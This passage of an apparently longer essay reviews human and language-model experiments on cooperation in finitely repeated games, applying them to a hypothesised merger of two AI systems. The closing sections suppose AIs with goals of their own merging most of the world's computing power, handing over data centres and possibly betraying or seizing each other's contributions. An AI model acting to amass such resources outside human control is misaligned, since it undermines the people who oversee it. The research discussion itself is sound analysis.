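In a follow-up, each student played one-minute games divided into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 rounds, which fairly closely resembles splitting a fixed exchange into smaller parts. Cooperation never developed with two or four rounds. It rose steadily as the rounds got shorter, and with 60 it was close to the level in continuous play.

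Friedman and Oprea explain this with a version of epsilon-equilibrium, in which players put up with small losses. Suppose a player plans to cooperate to the end unless its partner defects first. Compared with predicting the partner's move perfectly, this plan loses at most

(x + y − 10) × τ

points, where x is the rate for defecting against a cooperator, y is the rate for mutual defection, and τ is the time needed to react, as a fraction of the game. If x is 18 and y is 4, the plan could cost 1.5 points, or 7.5 cents, with eight rounds. In continuous play, where people reacted in about a hundredth of the minute, it could cost only 0.6 cents. Defecting much too early could cost far more than that.

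From this they derived a formula that predicts the median pair's rate of cooperation. With these payoffs it predicts 47 percent for eight rounds and 93 percent for 60, and the follow-up results were close to its predictions. These results are good evidence about people playing for cents. But as Friedman and Oprea acknowledge, other epsilon-equilibria of the same game would give different predictions, and a player that never ignored a gain would still take the last 0.6 cents.

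### Fixed and random endings

In theory, an unpredictable ending should help players cooperate, because they have no last step to reason back from. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* with 240 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna. Players could change their choice about six times a second. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, and others ended at random after an average of 20 or 60 seconds.

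| Expected length | Average cooperation, known ending | Average cooperation, random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 66% | 67% |
| 20 seconds | 63% | 52% |

The random ending made no real difference in the long games and reduced cooperation in the short ones. Earlier experiments with a few separate rounds had found the opposite.

Bigoni and colleagues think the explanation is learning. When games last 20 seconds on average but end at random, some are very short, and in those, defecting from the start earns more than cooperating. They estimate that someone who always defected against a conditional cooperator earned 0.48 points per second in the short random games, but only 0.14 in the short fixed ones. Mutual cooperation earned 1. Because defection did relatively well in the random games, people took longer to give it up. In a further version, players knew each game's length in advance,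 but the lengths varied just as they had in the random games. Average cooperation was 57 percent, so the unpredictability itself seems to explain part of the lower cooperation in the random games. The learning effect may matter little to AIs that can calculate the value of cooperating instead of discovering it by trial and error.

In the games with fixed endings, people defected later as they gained experience. In the 60-second games, cooperation broke down about 18 seconds before the end at first, but only 7 seconds before the end in the last few games. In the 20-second games, the gap shrank from about 7 seconds to 4.

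Bigoni and colleagues suggest that unraveling doesn't apply because continuous time has no last period. But their software accepted a new choice only every 0.16 seconds, so a 20-second game had about 125 moments of choice, including a last one. A player who reasoned backward exactly could have started there. The players either didn't reason this way or didn't expect their partners to.

### How defection spreads with experience

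When games have a few distinct rounds, defection does move to earlier rounds, though slowly. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and reported a new one at New York University. Games in the new experiment had four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult. Each person played 20 or 30 games, with a new randomly chosen partner for each.

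They also calculated how much trust each game requires. Suppose a player considers only two plans, which are to defect throughout or to cooperate until the partner defects. Cooperating is the better plan if the chance that the partner will also cooperate is more than

ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

Here H is the number of rounds, g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both g and ℓ are measured relative to the gain from a round of mutual cooperation.

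| Game | Trust required | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |

The two middle games require the same amount of trust, and people cooperated about as much at the start of each, even though one has twice as many rounds. This counts against the common view that people cooperate in longer games because they can't reason back through so many steps. A longer game increases what they can gain from a cooperative partner without increasing what they lose from a single betrayal.

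Splitting a fixed stake should have a similar effect, because it makes each betrayal smaller without changing the total gain. If the stake in the difficult game were spread over 100 rounds, the trust required would fall to about 3 percent. But this calculation leaves out a third plan, which is to cooperate for most of the game and defect just before the partner does. Exact optimizers would consider that plan, and the unraveling argument starts from it.

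People gradually discovered it too. With practice they settled on cooperating up to some round and defecting from then on. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played, among pairs that got past the first round without a defection. Meanwhile, first-round cooperation rose because people made fewer erratic early defections. According to Embrey and colleagues, these two trends explain why earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether people learn to reason backward.

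Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each person's choices and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation stayed above 80 percent, but fourth-round cooperation fell to about 20 percent and was still falling. In the other three games, cooperation soon dropped below 10 percent. The simulations don't rule out cooperation settling above zero.

In a much longer experiment by Mao and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games online over 20 weekdays. The first defection came earlier in the games as the experiment went on, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a significant amount. They seem to have sustained cooperation among the other players, much as a small chance of meeting an indifferent player can in theory.

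More careful reasoning may weaken cooperation. In an experiment by Kagel and McGee, pairs of people discussed each choice and played as a team. Teams defected earlier than individuals, and their cooperation unraveled faster, though it never disappeared. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing. Two AIs would be less likely to overlook this possibility.

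### Giving in small instalments

Contributing to a shared fund is closer to pooling, because nobody can take a contribution back. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) tested Schelling's idea that small contributions build trust, using such a fund. People were put in groups of three, and each person received six chips worth 10 cents apiece. Every chip in the fund paid 5 cents to each member, up to a target of 12 chips. Some groups contributed in a single round and others in four. In 8 of the 20 sessions, reaching the target also paid each member a 10-cent bonus.

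In theory, the bonus can make the last step worth taking. Suppose each member gives one chip per round for four rounds, and everyone stops if anyone falls short. A member who follows this plan ends with 90 cents, while one who keeps the last chip ends with 85 because the group misses the bonus. Without the bonus, following the plan would yield only 80 cents, so each member would keep the last chip and would then have no reason to give the earlier ones. The bonus is not enough in a single round, where each member would have to give four chips at once, because it can justify giving two at most.

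The table shows the average number of chips each group contributed. There were 300 people in all, and each played 15 games.

| How members contributed | With the bonus | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Four rounds | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Four rounds, without learning what others gave | Not tested | 4.2 |

Instalments roughly doubled giving, with or without the bonus. The bonus helped a little in the four-round games, where groups reached the target 38 times out of 300 with it and 18 times without. Duffy and colleagues found no significant evidence that instalments worked better with a bonus.

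Schelling's explanation did only slightly better. When members could see what others gave, they were two to four times as likely to contribute after someone else had just done so. Yet hiding this information reduced total giving only slightly, and the difference was at best marginally significant. Duffy and colleagues suspect that many contributions were mistakes or habit. In each round, roughly 10 to 15 percent of people gave something even though nobody else had just contributed, and they had four rounds in which to do so. Duffy and colleagues also note that six chips may be too few for small steps to work.

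An AI that calculates exactly wouldn't make these mistakes, so the doubling probably doesn't carry over to a merger. The reasoning about the bonus might, because it doesn't depend on mistakes. If completing the successor benefits the last contributor enough, a small last transfer is worth making even without an exit cost. The students rarely managed this, but they couldn't talk to each other and had several plans to choose from, whereas merging parents would agree on a schedule first.

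### Language models with a known last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 language models in ten-round games. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than 54 percent of the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round. Typically, 10 to 20 percent of people still cooperate at the end of such games.

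Gemini 3 Pro's play fits only the first step of backward induction. Full backward induction would mean defecting from round one. Some other models in the study kept cooperating in the last round, and their written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Others defected throughout, whatever their opponent did. The study doesn't establish whether the cooperative models valued fairness or just didn't apply backward induction.

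To see whether a known ending changes a model's play, researchers can tell the model either the number of rounds or the chance that each round will be followed by another. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses this design for the prisoner's dilemma, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a similar one for a game in which players contribute tokens. In the second study, a model with 32 billion parameters gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the ending was uncertain. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept giving its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested. It apparently associated a fixed ending with less cooperation without working out what to do when the end came. No model in that study reasoned backward, though the paper suggests larger models might.

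These experiments are easy to misread. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* compared its models with the backward-induction prediction, although the prompts gave only the current round number, not the total. A later version corrected this.

Another common test is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing. Passing pays off only if the other player passes too. By backward induction, the first player should take the larger share at once, but people rarely do. In a 1992 experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey, fewer than 10 percent stopped at the first opportunity, even after ten games.

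*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives language models a six-step centipede game with two possible endings. In one version, the players face a deadline that encourages each to take first. In the other, they share the pot equally if both keep passing. Backward induction predicts that both versions end immediately. The paper studies how to steer a model by giving it a social value orientation, roughly the weight it puts on another player's payoff. If a prompt can change how a model plays, the model's choice at the last step may be weak evidence of what an AI with fixed goals of its own would do.

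The main gap in this evidence is step size. The results show how some models respond to a known or uncertain ending, but not what happens when researchers divide a fixed stake into more and smaller steps, as Friedman and Oprea did with people. They also don't show whether the same models, playing each other over hundreds of games, would defect earlier and earlier.

### How much carries over to a merger

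The human experiments are clearest about people who have very little at stake. In Friedman and Oprea's continuous game, at least with the payoffs used above, planning to cooperate to the end could cost a student at most 1.2 percent of the earnings from full cooperation, or 0.6 cents. A student can ignore that amount, but two AIs merging most of the world's computing power might not ignore the loss of 1.2 percent of it.

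The players could also recover from a betrayal more easily than a parent could. When someone in the continuous game defected before the last ten seconds, the pair went back to cooperating 85 percent of the time. A parent that has handed over its data centres may not get a second chance. No player in any of these experiments could seize what the others had contributed, which is the worst danger in an undefended pool.

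People's cooperation doesn't show that the unraveling argument is harmless. Practice moved defection earlier in Embrey and colleagues' games, and discussion did the same for teams. Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round and a smaller model didn't, although the two played different games. This hints that better reasoners play closer to what the theory predicts. The evidence is weak because language models learn from human writing, which includes both ordinary cooperation and textbook accounts of the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that defects in round ten could be repeating a familiar answer.

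No experiment here tests an actual merger or the exit costs that would make small steps safe for exact optimizers. Researchers could already test those exit costs with software agents. In the earlier swap with an exit cost of 0.5, exact optimizers can exchange everything in 200 equal rounds but exchange nothing if there are only 199. Agents that cooperate out of habit would probably behave almost the same in both cases.
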